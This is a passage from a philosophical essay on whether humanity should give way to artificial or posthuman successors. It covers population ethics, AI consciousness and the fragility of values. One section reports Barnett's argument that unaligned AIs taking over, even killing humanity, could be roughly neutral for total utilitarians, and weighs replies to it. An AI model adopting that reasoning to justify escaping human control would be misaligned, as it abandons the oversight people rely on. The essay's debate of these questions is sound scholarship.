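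He also assumes that we could fairly easily leave our faults out of our successors. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. So we age and fall ill, want things we can never have, give in to temptations that harm us, and treat outsiders cruelly. A designer would not have to copy any of this. He may be right about the first generation of artificial minds, but the kind of competition Bostrom and Assadi describe could bring some of these faults back, because aggression is sometimes an advantage.

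### From not harming to helping

The argument depends on Shiller's Future Beneficence Principle, according to which we should make later generations much better off whenever we can do so at a "comparatively low cost", even if that changes who will exist.

The last clause is there because of a puzzle philosophers call the non-identity problem. Almost any large policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore which people are born. Suppose we burn coal freely for a century. The people who then live in a hotter world would never have existed if we had stopped, so as long as their lives are worth living, we have not made any of them worse off.

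Most people think the coal-burning would still be wrong. Shiller bases a Future Nonmaleficence Principle on that thought. It forbids us to benefit ourselves by doing far greater harm to future generations, even if we change who they are. He then argues that anyone who accepts this ban on harming the future should also accept a duty to benefit it, because there is no good place to draw a line between the two.

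Shiller is suspicious of appeals to the distinction between doing and allowing, on which burning coal produces a worse future while refusing to make a sacrifice merely lets one happen. He thinks the distinction seems plausible mainly because it tends to coincide with the one between intending a harm and foreseeing it, and neither of his principles concerns intentions.

Another objection is that lowering well-being may be worse than failing to raise it. But if our choice determines who exists, it doesn't raise or lower any particular person's well-being. We can only choose between a group with better lives and a different group with worse ones, so a duty not to choose the worse lives is a duty to choose the better ones. A critic could still say that we must not make the future worse than it was already going to be, but need not make it better. Shiller answers that when the future depends so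 heavily on what we decide, it may not have been going to turn out any particular way before we decided.

He adds that nearly every policy with large effects on the far future will do some harm there, so if only harms counted, we could hardly do anything. This shows that benefits must count for something, but not that they count as much as harms. One could hold that it takes two units of benefit to make up for one unit of harm. On that view, the coal-burning would still be wrong and many good policies would still be right. But the view would not avoid Shiller's conclusion if the successors' lives were good enough.

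Shiller argues that human lives are far from the best possible, and that the land, energy and effort that support them could produce more well-being if we used them to support artificial creatures. He compares our choice to that of prospective parents. The ethicist Julian Savulescu holds that parents should select the child who can expect the best life, out of those they could have. If that would be an artificial child, Shiller thinks it is irrelevant that the child is made of silicon. He finds it about as plausible that we should replace all other animal life on Earth, since wild animals suffer so much.

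### How humanity would end

Shiller does not want anyone to die early. He says his proposal does not justify forcing the change on people who object, and does not involve anyone's suicide. People would have artificial children instead of human ones, or each human generation would be much smaller than the last. If every couple had one child, for example, 10 billion people would dwindle to about nine in thirty generations, or roughly nine hundred years. The last humans need not be lonely, he says, because they would have their artificial descendants for company.

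He also leaves open how strong our reason to replace ourselves would be. He says that doing so is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but he doesn't claim that refusing would be wrong or that anyone should stop people from having natural children.

With these limits, the plan might never lead to extinction. Suppose that 99% of people are persuaded and have no human children, while the other 100 million have three children per couple. Their numbers would grow by half in each generation, and after twelve generations there would be more than 10 billion humans again. Only people who reject the argument would leave human descendants, and their children may well reject it too. Shiller could reply that the proposal is about what we should all do and doesn't predict what we will do. But then it gives much less guidance to someone who knows that many others will refuse.

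### Objections and ways out

Shiller considers the objection that our imperfections make our lives better. An achievement means more if we might have failed, and a person who could have anything at once might be happy but lead a meaningless life. He grants much of this. But he argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had exactly the right amount of misery, and that we don't act as if we believe they do. Nobody feels lucky to be prone to cancer, or teaches their children to be bad with money so that they will appreciate solvency later. If some imperfections do improve a life, we could build them into our successors in whatever amounts were best for them. We could make creatures that die, gamble, or look for love and usually fail to find it.

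Others would rather perfect human beings than replace them. Shiller thinks it will probably be easier to start afresh than to repair bodies and minds that nobody designed for repair. Even perfect humans would need food and space, and we have already turned much of the Earth's surface into farmland. His reply is stronger against flesh-and-blood humans than against uploaded minds, which would need no farms. Someone who followed Minsky's gradual route from flesh to machine might save many of the same resources without replacing anybody.

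The remaining objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could be far more varied than we are, since all humans share much the same body and mind. We have also done great damage to natural diversity, and an artificial population might live on part of the Earth and leave the rest to nature. He doubts it is fair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. Finally, he says we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. But then there would be no terminal extinction, so he would be giving up the most striking part of his thesis.

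Shiller accepts that some readers will find the conclusion so unbelievable that they take the argument as proof that one of its premises is false. He suggests three premises they might reject. They could deny that we can create artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had. He calls this very reasonable, but says it avoids the moral question, which better science might force them to face. They could say that humans have some value that nothing else can replace, although he can't think what it would be, other than being natural, and he sees no reason to treat that as especially important. Or they could say that we owe very little to future generations, which he considers an extreme view with few adherents.

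### A worked example

Suppose the Earth can support either 10 billion humans, each with a welfare of 10, or 40 billion successors, each with a welfare of 20. A life with a welfare of zero is neither better nor worse than no life. The humans would have a total welfare of 100 billion, and the successors would have 800 billion.

The successors might not be conscious, however, and we can assume that they would then have no welfare. If the probability that they are conscious is *p*, the expected welfare of their future is 800*p* billion. The two futures are equally good when 800*p* = 100, so *p* is one in eight. Someone who considers only expected welfare should favour replacement at any higher probability. At one in seven, they should favour it even though they think there is a six in seven chance that nobody would be left to feel anything.

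Replacement would probably also make living people worse off. Suppose that 10 billion people are alive and that each loses two units of welfare, perhaps because they wanted human grandchildren. They lose this whether or not the successors are conscious, so the futures are now equal when 800*p* − 20 = 100, which makes *p* 15 per cent. If each person loses all 10 units, *p* rises to 25 per cent.

But only one generation bears this loss, and many might enjoy the benefit. Over a hundred generations, the humans would have 10,000 billion units of welfare and the successors 80,000 billion. Even if the living lost everything, the required probability would rise only from 12.5 to 12.625 per cent. A terrible loss can therefore be "comparatively low" when compared with the whole of the future. Shiller plainly intends something stricter, because he says humanity would have to be able to die out in relative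 comfort. That condition is humane, but adding up welfare does not support it.

The example also assumes that conscious successors would be happy. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes the view that digital minds could almost entirely determine how good the future is, since they would be cheap to copy and might have kinds of experience that no biological creature can have. On this view, they could make the future extremely bad as well as extremely good. If there is a one in four chance that conscious successors would have a welfare of −20 instead of 20, their expected welfare falls by half and the required probability of consciousness doubles to one in four, before we count any harm to the living.

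The most important factor is how efficiently the successors turn resources into welfare. In the example they are eight times as efficient as we are, so the required chance that they are conscious is one in eight. If they were a thousand times as efficient, a chance of one in a thousand would be enough. If they were only as efficient as humans, we would have to be certain that they were conscious. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, treats equal efficiency as a reasonable starting assumption and predicts that digital minds will improve over time. It also raises the possibility that no mind can have much more welfare than a human, or that a mind running at a thousand times our speed gains no welfare from the extra speed, because welfare depends on clock time.

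Forty billion is a plausible population of digital minds. Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) suggests there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though he thinks the true numbers could differ by several orders of magnitude. He counts systems with outward traits such as stable goals, a personality and general intelligence, so we can't infer from his estimate how many would feel anything. He also expects the most common kind to be virtual friends, assistants and game characters, whose numbers depend on human demand. Such a population would live alongside us, and much of it would have no purpose if we disappeared.

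### Other ways of valuing a population

The example so far has used the total view, on which the best population is the one with the most total welfare. The same numbers lead to different answers on other views. The table leaves out losses to people already alive and counts a world in which nobody is conscious as zero.

| View | Human future | Successors' future, if conscious | Probability of consciousness at which they are equal |
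|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 100 billion | 800 billion | 1 in 8 |
| Average welfare | 10 | 20 | 1 in 2 |
| Extra weight for the worse off (square root of each person's welfare, added up) | 32 billion | 179 billion | About 18 per cent |
| Strict person-affecting view | Not better for anyone | Not better for anyone | None |

On the average view, the number of successors makes no difference. A single one with a welfare of 20 would be better than 10 billion humans at 10. This view can favor our disappearance even when the total view does not. If the humans could survive alongside the successors without using any of their resources, total welfare would rise from 800 billion to 900 billion, but average welfare would fall from 20 to 18. The average view therefore implies that it is worse for these 10 billion people to exist and enjoy their lives, which is a good reason to doubt it.

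On the total view, the only reason not to keep humans is that we use up resources. Suppose we kept 1 per cent of those resources, enough for 100 million people. Total welfare would then be 793 billion instead of 800 billion, a loss of less than 1 per cent. A strict maximiser would still prefer to have no humans, but somebody who gives even a little weight to anything besides welfare could easily accept that loss. The total view therefore provides a strong argument for giving most resources to better-off successors, but only a weak one for eliminating humans.

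Giving extra weight to the worse off does little to help the case against replacing humanity. Additional welfare counts for less when it goes to someone who is already doing well, so the successors' advantage shrinks from eight times to a little under six. The advantage remains large because each new happy life still counts as an improvement, and there are four successors for every human.

The strict person-affecting view, by contrast, says that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Creating a happy successor does not make that successor better off, because if it had not been created, it would not have existed to be worse off. The same is true of future humans. On this view, we should therefore compare the two futures only by how they affect people who already exist. Replacement is bad if it would make those people unhappy, and good if they would enjoy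 life more without having children.

This view blocks Shiller's argument, but it also implies that burning coal for a century would be fine as long as different people existed as a result. Shiller uses this implication to argue that future people matter even when we choose who they are. So his charge that we would owe the future very little is fair against the strict version of the view.

Many people hold a less strict view, that we have good reason not to create miserable beings but no reason to create happy ones. This view rules out the coal-burning only if it would make some later lives not worth living. It also seems to count against replacement, since successors might be miserable, and their being happy would be no reason to create them. But human children can be miserable too, so people who hold this view need some further reason to want humanity to continue.

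### Whether it matters if AIs are aligned

Many people who work on AI alignment, which means trying to make AIs want what humans want, fear that unaligned AIs could take over and ruin the long-term future. Matthew Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) that total utilitarians, who want as much welfare as possible and don't mind whose it is, have no clear reason to agree. If unaligned AIs killed us all, a civilisation of AIs would remain. That civilisation would be good by utilitarian standards if its members were conscious and got what they wanted.

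Barnett thinks this could be true even if they wanted something that seems silly to us. Wanting to make paperclips is not obviously less worthy than wanting a luxury wristwatch, and conscious paperclip-makers might find their work satisfying. By the same reasoning, the moon-keeper could be very happy with its moons. Barnett also expects real unaligned AIs to have less strange values, because they would learn largely from things humans have written. He quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who is less hopeful. Christiano thinks it is just as accurate to compare AIs to corporations as to our children, and just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe.

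A total utilitarian would still have reason to support alignment if aligned AIs were more likely to be conscious, or more likely to fill the universe with happy beings. Barnett finds only weak evidence for either. He suspects that any sufficiently sophisticated mind will be conscious, whatever its goals. Few humans are total utilitarians. People breed conscious creatures in large numbers mainly for food, and most would rather protect wild land than build data centres on it, even if the data centres could hold immense numbers of happy minds. Unaligned AIs might not share these preferences, and so might do better by utilitarian standards than AIs that serve us.

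He concludes that alignment is roughly neutral on the total view, with great uncertainty in both directions. He doesn't think this makes alignment pointless, because it is clearly good for people alive now. It is also clearly good in the view of anyone who thinks the human species should continue whatever else happens, though he rejects that view as speciesist.

A commenter under the post replies that Barnett focuses on the wrong source of value. Barnett mostly discusses the welfare of beings who work and consume. The commenter expects nearly all the value in the future to come from beings that somebody creates on purpose to have good lives. A computer designed to hold as much happiness as possible could hold vastly more than one designed to run an economy.

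Suppose that each tenth of the world's computing power yields one unit of welfare when people use it for ordinary purposes, and 100 units when they use it to create good lives. If people use one tenth to create good lives and the rest for ordinary purposes, the total is 109 units, 100 of which come from that one tenth. A civilisation in which nobody wanted to create good lives would have 10 units, less than a tenth as much, even if all its members were conscious and satisfied. The commenter suggests that a minority of altruists could acquire much more than a tenth, because most people might prefer to compete for status by buying land on Earth or the most impressive stars, and would sell their computing power cheaply.

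Barnett answers that happiness counts just as much if an AI creates it for itself. He adds that unaligned AIs could be more utilitarian than we are. The commenter thinks that selfish AIs would have little reason to create many other happy beings, so the total would stay small. Even AIs that did try to create good experiences might disagree with us about which experiences are good, and what they made could easily be worth a hundredth as much by our standards, or less.

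Another commenter offers a simple model of why we should trust humans more than AIs. In it, there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. If humans shape the future and each set they hold has equal influence, yours has a weight of one in a thousand. If unaligned AIs hold a random selection of the million, yours has an average weight of one in a million. Barnett replies that this reasoning should make us afraid of our own grandchildren, since utilitarianism hardly existed five hundred years ago. The model also assumes that AIs get their values at random, which he denies. The commenter's better reason to expect a difference is that some humans became utilitarians partly because we feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and AIs might have none of these.

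The idea that most value comes from deliberate creation seems to me to be the strongest point against Barnett.

It means total utilitarians should care a great deal about who controls the future's resources, even if every candidate is conscious, but it does not favour humans as such. The same commenter says that anyone who shared Barnett's assumptions should want humanity to willingly hand most resources to carefully designed AI successors. That is close to what Shiller proposes, and very different from letting AIs that escape our control take over.

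We also have a reason to keep the choice open. An aligned civilisation could still create alien minds later if their spread through the universe turned out to be good, but a takeover would be hard to undo. Barnett objects that waiting is not neutral either, because the people alive today would die in the meantime and a new generation with its own values would replace them. That is true, but that generation could still decide to create alien minds, so waiting gives up much less than a takeover would.

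### Whether we would have a duty to disappear

Jon Rueda, in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity* (2022), asks whether the same reasoning would oblige us to turn ourselves into a different species by changing our genes. He starts from Savulescu's principle about choosing children, which applies only to people who are going to have a child anyway. Rueda thinks humanity as a whole meets this condition, because most people want it to have descendants of some kind. Under what he calls the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, humanity should aim to have posthuman descendants if they would have the best lives.

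Rueda then asks whether the principle implies a duty of self-extinction, and finds that it does if we combine it with a strong commitment to impartial benevolence. If each posthuman life contained twice the welfare of an average human life, a posthuman future would contain more total welfare than a human one as long as it had more than half as many people. On these assumptions our extinction would be a duty, whereas Shiller says only that it would be good and decent.

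Someone might object that posthumans don't exist yet, so they have no interests for us to serve. Rueda agrees that this is a problem for utilitarians who care only about satisfying preferences. But he thinks classical utilitarians can avoid it, because they want as much happiness as possible and can count the happiness of people who might exist.

Rueda nevertheless rejects the principle for three reasons, one of which he calls the replacement problem. Many people would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably have to share the world for a long time, with new inequalities and perhaps violence between them. A defender could say that a mixed world is still better than one with no posthumans, but Rueda points out that the principle aims at complete replacement.

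His next objection is about fairness between generations. Humans would pay for the research and live through the upheaval, animals would suffer in the experiments, and money that could have gone to fighting poverty would go to enhancement. Posthumans would get most of the benefit, and they might never exist, since an asteroid or a nuclear war could end the project halfway. Rueda admits that people along the way would gain something from enhancement, and that posthuman lives might be good enough to outweigh all these burdens, but he thinks it unfair to impose definite burdens for such an uncertain reward.

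Both objections are about the burdens and risks of the transition. They would matter less if the change were slow and voluntary and required little sacrifice, as Shiller wants. In the worked example, they would raise the probability of success we should demand, but they wouldn't show that replacement was wrong in principle. The fairness objection is stronger for anyone who thinks a large benefit to one group can't justify a serious burden on another. But classical utilitarians, who are most likely to accept the principle, think it can.

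Rueda calls his last objection the alignment problem, meaning a mismatch between what we value and what posthumans would value. We might give them long lives and great intelligence and find that they cared about neither. Bostrom argues in defence that we can judge these improvements by values we already have. But transhumanists also often say that we can no more imagine posthuman life than a chimpanzee can imagine ours, and Rueda points out that this makes it hard for them to be confident about what would be good for posthumans. Posthumans might even be dissatisfied with their own level of welfare and want to make way for a species that came after them.

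That last possibility follows from the argument for replacing us. If successors with a welfare of 20 should take the place of humans with a welfare of 10, then those successors should step aside for anyone who could reach 40. Shiller can say that the process would stop once somebody's life was as good as a life can be. But we would have to be able to compare the welfare of minds very different from our own to know when that point had arrived, or whether a proposed successor was a step towards it.

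## Whether experiences unlike ours can be good, and how we could know

### Lives nobody has tried

Anyone who says a successor's life is better than ours is judging a life no human has lived. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, thinks we already have good reason to expect that some posthuman lives would be excellent. He calls a being posthuman if its capacity for thought, emotion or lasting health greatly exceeds anything a present human could reach without new technology. A posthuman need not be alien to us, since someone whose edited genes let her live to two hundred would probably count on health alone. Bostrom also accepts that some posthuman lives could be as wretched as the worst human ones.

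Bostrom argues that far more ways of living are open to someone with posthuman capacities than to someone with human ones, because a longer life leaves room for more different courses and a more powerful mind can have more kinds of thought and feeling. He compares us to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley. If a sage climbed the ridge and reported plains, lakes and a sea, it would be odd for the others to assume that everything worth having is in the valley.

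It would be just as odd to assume that all unfamiliar experiences are pleasant. Suppose the value of each way of living is a random number between −100 and 100. If there are nine ways of living, we should expect the best to be worth about 80 and the worst about −80. If there are ninety-nine, we should expect about 98 and −98. The average is zero in both cases. Having more ways of living therefore helps people who can keep the ones they like and abandon the rest. It gives us no reassurance if competition decides how our descendants live, as in the futures Assadi describes.

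Bostrom also argues from what gifted people want. People with musical talent usually work harder at music than people without it, and he suspects that this would be true even in lifelong solitary confinement, with nobody to pay or praise them. If greater ability keeps making life richer up to the human limit, it would be strange if the benefit stopped exactly there. He admits that some people may have become gifted because they cared so much about music, which would make their eagerness weaker evidence of what the ability is worth. The argument still makes some gains just past our limits likely, but it gives us much less reason for confidence about minds as remote as the moon-keeper's.

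There may also be emotions that no human brain can produce. Bostrom suggests that we may all be like a child who can't understand why adults care so much about romantic love. But adults who have been in love can tell the child that it is worth waiting for, and nobody can yet tell us anything like that about posthuman emotions.

### Goods that belong to a species

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that radical enhancement could take away things we are right to value. He approves of moderate enhancement, which might give many people the speed of an Olympic sprinter, but opposes changes that would take them far beyond anything humans can now do. He bases this on what he calls species relativism, the view that what members of one species properly value may have no value for members of another.

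John Danaher's *The Species-Relativist Argument* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2011) fills in the steps that Agar's summary leaves out. On Danaher's reconstruction, the argument is that humans should pursue what promotes or honours their own values, but radical enhancement may create beings who are no longer human and whose experiences and ways of living may lack value for us, so we should not pursue it. Agar gets from "may" to "should not" by relying on a precautionary principle, on which even a small chance of a very bad outcome can rule out a policy. Danaher points out that the many versions of this principle differ over what counts as a bad outcome, how much evidence of danger is required and what we should do about the danger. Agar would have to choose one and defend it.

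Agar's argument also fails to distinguish between finding a life appealing for ourselves and thinking it good that somebody lives it. Few people would enjoy smelling lamp posts, but dog owners are glad that their dogs enjoy it. The argument may give a person a reason not to become posthuman, but it gives us much less reason to think that a world of contented posthumans would be bad, unless we care only about goods that we could enjoy ourselves.

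Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, doubts that the idea of a species adds much to Agar's case against radical enhancement. Agar uses the biological definition of a species, a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders, and he expects radical enhancement to create barriers to breeding. Blackford thinks these barriers would be mostly psychological and perhaps no greater than those that already exist between cultures or classes. Agar's more concrete worries don't depend on them. He fears, for example, that people who could live for many centuries would become terrified of accidents and lose their attachment to the people they now love. Both could happen even if they still had children with ordinary humans.

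Blackford also doubts that humans share a rich enough set of values for Agar to appeal to. Nearly everyone cares about their own children and the safety of their society, but beyond that people disagree a great deal. Some shared values may even count in favour of enhancement, because people in many societies resent illness, ageing and the limits of their own understanding. Human values also don't have to include remaining human.

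Bostrom considers a similar objection, that a good life for any creature means flourishing as the kind of creature it is. On this view, becoming posthuman might not benefit a human, just as becoming a rhododendron would not benefit a clover. He replies that people, unlike plants, have interests that depend on what they care about, or would care about under certain conditions. Many of our reasons also apply only while we remain as we are. For example, humans have reason to sleep, but that doesn't give us reason to refuse a change that would free us from needing to.

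Some losses would still be real. A woman who loves folk songs might become so clever that they bore her, and by her present values that would be a loss, even if she never missed them afterwards. Bostrom answers that people who learn to enjoy difficult music often go on enjoying simple tunes. He thinks the case for becoming posthuman is strongest when the change is gradual and freely chosen, adds new abilities without removing old ones, and leaves memories and friendships in place. He also accepts that the change might be bad for some people, such as a man whose deepest commitment is to a wife who badly wants him to stay human.

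### Choosing what we cannot imagine

Even if some unfamiliar lives are very good, we may have no way of recognising them in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul illustrates this in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) with an imagined offer to become a vampire. To choose rationally, you need to know how good life as a vampire would be for you. That requires knowing what it is like, which only vampires know. The book's reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* calls this the argument from radical ignorance.

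Real choices can have the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* includes the case of people who could gain a new sense through surgery. Suppose a woman deaf from birth learns that an operation has a 90% chance of giving her hearing. The usual way to assess a gamble is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. She can't do this because she doesn't know how valuable hearing would be to her.

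Paul adds that the experience may change what you want. Vampires might all say they are delighted with their new lives, but they would be judging by vampire preferences. You have to decide whether to go by the preferences you have now or the ones you would have afterwards.

Blackford replies that people make choices like this all the time, when they have children, join an army or train as doctors. They can do so partly because their values already allow for some change, and partly because they can watch others who have gone before them. Nobody has yet undergone radical enhancement, so he recommends approaching it through moderate enhancement, with pauses to take stock. This would help, but at each pause the previous step would already have changed the people judging the results. After twenty steps, they might approve of a life that would have appalled the people who started.

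Paul's problem applies only partly to descendants. According to *Who are you?*, her central point is that nobody can make such a choice both rationally and authentically, because an authentic choice has to come from knowledge that only the experience can provide. Authenticity matters less when we are deciding what other beings will be like, since we are not choosing who to be ourselves. Parents do not need to know what it will be like to be their child. But we would still not know whether our descendants' experiences were good, and a mistake would affect far more minds than our own.

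Some evidence suggests that people underrate lives they have not lived. Bostrom notes that many able-bodied people say they would rather die than be paraplegic, while most people who have become paraplegic find their lives worth living. He also cites a study in which 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 said how much of their remaining life they would give up for excellent health. About 41 per cent would give up no time at all, and another 28 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve. The people who might have had to make decisions for them expected them to give up much more.

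If we misjudge members of our own species this badly, our dismay at a strange descendant's way of life is weak evidence that the life is bad. But we learned of our mistakes from people who could describe their lives in our language, and most of the paraplegics had also known life before their injury. John Stuart Mill thought the best judge between two pleasures is someone who has experienced both. Forty, the upload whose copies merge their memories every night, meets that condition because it remembers living as one ordinary person. Its testimony would be good evidence, as long as the change had not also altered what it was willing to approve of. The moon-keeper has never been anything like us, so it could not make the comparison even if we could understand it.

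### Roden's argument for making posthumans

In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), the philosopher David Roden treats humanity as a network of people together with the languages, cities, machines and institutions they depend on. His posthumans are descendants that technology has changed so much that they can leave this network and get by without it. He does not assume that they would be better than us, or even that we could compare their lives with ours. They might think without anything like sentences, and so have no beliefs or wishes of the kind we could report. They might have experiences but no sense of being a self, in which case they might be unable to experience themselves as having a life that goes well or badly.

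Roden thinks that this leaves us at an impasse. It would be irresponsible to ignore posthumans when we decide which technologies to develop, but we may be unable to take them into account. His way out can be set down in five steps:

1. We ought to assess what our technology may lead to, and it may lead to posthumans.
2. We cannot tell what posthumans would be like, in the ways that matter morally, before any exist.
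3. So we can assess them only once some of them exist.
4. If we have an interest in assessing something, we have an interest in bringing about the conditions in which we can assess it.
5. So we have an interest in making posthumans, or in becoming posthuman ourselves.

Roden supports step 2 by arguing that nobody can work out the results of some processes without letting them run. He allows that once the first posthumans had appeared, people might learn to interpret them and to predict what others of the same sort would be like. But step 2 is too strong if it means that we can know nothing beforehand. Engineers who deliberately built a mind to feel constant terror could know beforehand that they were doing something wrong.

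Step 4 is the weakest. A doctor who wants to know whether a new drug is poisonous has reason to run a small trial that she can stop, but not to put the drug in the water supply. Suppose posthumans are equally likely to make the world 100 units better or 100 units worse. Creating them irreversibly has an expected value of zero. A trial that made the world one unit worse, but reliably showed which outcome to expect and left us free to stop, would have an expected value of 49.

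Roden, however, defines posthumans as beings that can function outside the human network. A being we could easily switch off would hardly qualify, so we might be unable to stop a trial involving real posthumans. He allows that separation could be gradual, and that some minds might think in both human and posthuman ways and interpret between them. Such minds might make a trial possible, which would be a reason to study small departures from human life, much as Blackford recommends, rather than to make beings that have already separated from us.

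Roden expects the objection that we should take precautions against something that could go so wrong. He answers that a rule against any technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid nearly everything, including the decision to give a technology up. A milder rule would require some evidence that a particular technology is dangerous, and he thinks we won't have it until posthumans are almost here. A review of his book *Posthuman Life* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* compares this to a bridge that we may not notice until we have crossed it. The lack of warning signs is a good reason to doubt that precautions would work, but it doesn't justify going ahead.

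In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) comes close to conceding the main difficulty. He writes that we can evaluate posthuman prospects only by bringing them about, and so cannot deliberate about becoming posthuman without pre-empting our own deliberation. The assessment would come too late to inform that decision, though it could still help with later ones.

He also argues that someone can have an experience without understanding much about it. People can see a very fine difference between two shades but be unable to remember it a moment later. Posthumans might likewise be unable to describe their own experience, to us or to themselves. They could still know whether it was pleasant, since that takes far less insight, and this is much of what we would want to ask them.

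### Strange experience and no experience

The moon-keeper feels something, even if we can't imagine what, but other successors might feel nothing. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, so on their view a universe of unconscious machines would contain no welfare. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the phrase "a Disneyland without children" for a technologically advanced society with nobody there to benefit from it.

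A society of unconscious machines might still have some value on other theories of well-being, which Alexandre Erler discusses in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), a commentary on Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça's proposal to prepare artificial successors in case humanity dies out. Some philosophers think it is good for us to get what we want, to know things, to excel, to be virtuous or to have valuable relationships, whether or not these feel like anything. If a mind could have these goods without being conscious, such a society might have many of them. Erler adds that some of us might even survive as such machines. Many philosophers hold that a person survives if there is a strong enough chain of memories, beliefs and desires, and perhaps such a chain doesn't require consciousness.

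Erler himself is not persuaded. He imagines you being offered many extra years of life, all spent in a state like a sleepwalker's. You might gain encyclopaedic knowledge and become a superb pianist without ever being aware of it. You might even finish a great novel, but nobody would ever consciously read it. He thinks few of us would want those years. They would be added to an ordinary life and replace nothing, so if we don't want them, we seem to think they are worth very little. Erler also imagines a world of unconscious systems like AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. These systems keep surpassing past achievements in science and the arts, but there are no conscious observers. He doubts that such a world would have much value.

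A defender of unconscious goods could reply that conscious beings are bound to be prejudiced in favour of consciousness. But the defender would also have to explain which unconscious goals count. Bostrom points out that we speak only metaphorically when we say a clock needs winding, since nothing is good or bad for the clock. If it is good for an unconscious AI when its moons reach the right temperature, the defender has to explain why it isn't good for a thermostat when a room does. The AI makes plans and the thermostat does not, but it is hard to see why planning should make success good for an AI that feels nothing.

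Unconscious successors would at least not suffer. Most people who think a world of such successors would be worth nothing should still prefer it to one full of misery. Some people care so much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness that they might also prefer unconscious successors to a human future. But for anyone who hopes for a future better than ours, much depends on whether artificial minds will be conscious.

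Experts are far from agreement about that. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 825 American adults. By subjective experience they meant having a point of view of one's own, from which one perceives things and feels pleasure or pain. These were the median estimates of the chance that an AI system with such experience would exist:

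| Year | AI researchers | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| 2100 | 70% | 60% |

The medians don't show how widely the estimates varied. The researchers' average estimate for 2024 was 12 per cent, far above the median, because some gave much higher figures than the rest. Publishing on AI also doesn't make someone an expert on consciousness. The forecasts are about whether any conscious system will exist, and minds that replaced us might be of a different kind, so we can't simply compare these figures with the one in eight chance at which Shiller's replacement became worthwhile in the worked example above.

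Dreksler and her colleagues also asked how likely it was that we could tell if an AI system had subjective experience. The median answer in both groups was 60 per cent. Someone who accepted both of the researchers' medians would think there was a 42 per cent chance that a conscious AI will exist by 2100 and we will be able to tell, and a 28 per cent chance that one will exist by then without our being able to tell.

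The median researcher wanted to be about 65 per cent confident that a system had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration, and the public's figure was almost the same. That threshold seems high for sparing a machine from possible pain, which might require very little of us, but it is low for letting machines take over the future, because if we were wrong, there might be no beings left with subjective experience.

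### What an outsider could tell

We already judge animals' lives by observing them, mostly by what they avoid and what they will give up to avoid it. If strange descendants kept trying to escape from a state, and gave up a lot to stay out of it, we would likewise have some reason to think it was bad for them. With artificial minds, we would also have to ask whether the behaviour came from feeling, because an AI that learned to talk from human writing could describe agony perfectly without having felt any. Most of the public in the survey thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge. Most researchers thought it would not, and if they are right, even very skilled behaviour would not prove that an AI had experiences.

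Choices are often a better guide than statements. Bostrom mentions a survey in which only 27 per cent of people said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. But 64 per cent said yes when asked later whether living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no alcohol. He suspects that the second question felt more like a real decision. We could likewise watch whether descendants leave a way of life, or undo a change in themselves, when they are free to. This works only for minds with fairly stable wants. Roden imagines beings that can rewrite any part of themselves at will, and argues that they might have no use for ideas such as belief and desire. Even a less extreme mind could edit itself to want whatever it already had, and its contentment would then be weak evidence that its life was good by any standard we could recognise.

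Variety is easiest to see from outside. We could count the arts, sciences and ways of life in an alien civilisation without understanding any of them, and if their number kept growing, the civilisation would at least have avoided the endless repetitive work that Bostrom fears. But Erler's world of unconscious programs could have just as much variety, so we would need a separate reason to think anyone was enjoying it.

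We could probably recognise some terrible futures from outside, but we would find it much harder to be sure that a future was good, especially if its minds had little in common with ours. The lake-diggers would be easy to judge, because they feel hunger, grief and sunlight as we do, and we could ask them whether they were happy. Forty could tell us how its present life compares with its old one. We might learn only that the moon-keeper never stops tending its moons, which a machine with no feelings could also do.

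## The argument that small differences in values destroy most of the worth

Even if we somehow learned that the moon-keeper enjoys its existence, we would not know what it would do with a galaxy, because that depends on what it wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a mind could want nearly everything we want and still create a future whose loss we wouldn't mourn. In *Value is Fragile*, on the website Read the Sequences, he writes that a future will contain almost nothing of worth without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards by which we revise our morals, such as the wish to hear both sides before judging. This claim is usually called the fragility of value.

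### One missing value

Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all of our values but lacks our dislike of repetition. It works out the best experience it can have and replays it until the end of time. Another mind knows which feelings we enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery, met the perfect lover and helped a friend, but has done none of them. In his last example, a mind values everything we value except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. He isn't sure such a mind is possible, because consciousness still puzzles him.

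He claims that several of our values, though not necessarily all, are so important that losing just one of these would ruin the future.

### Why good strangeness needs a cause

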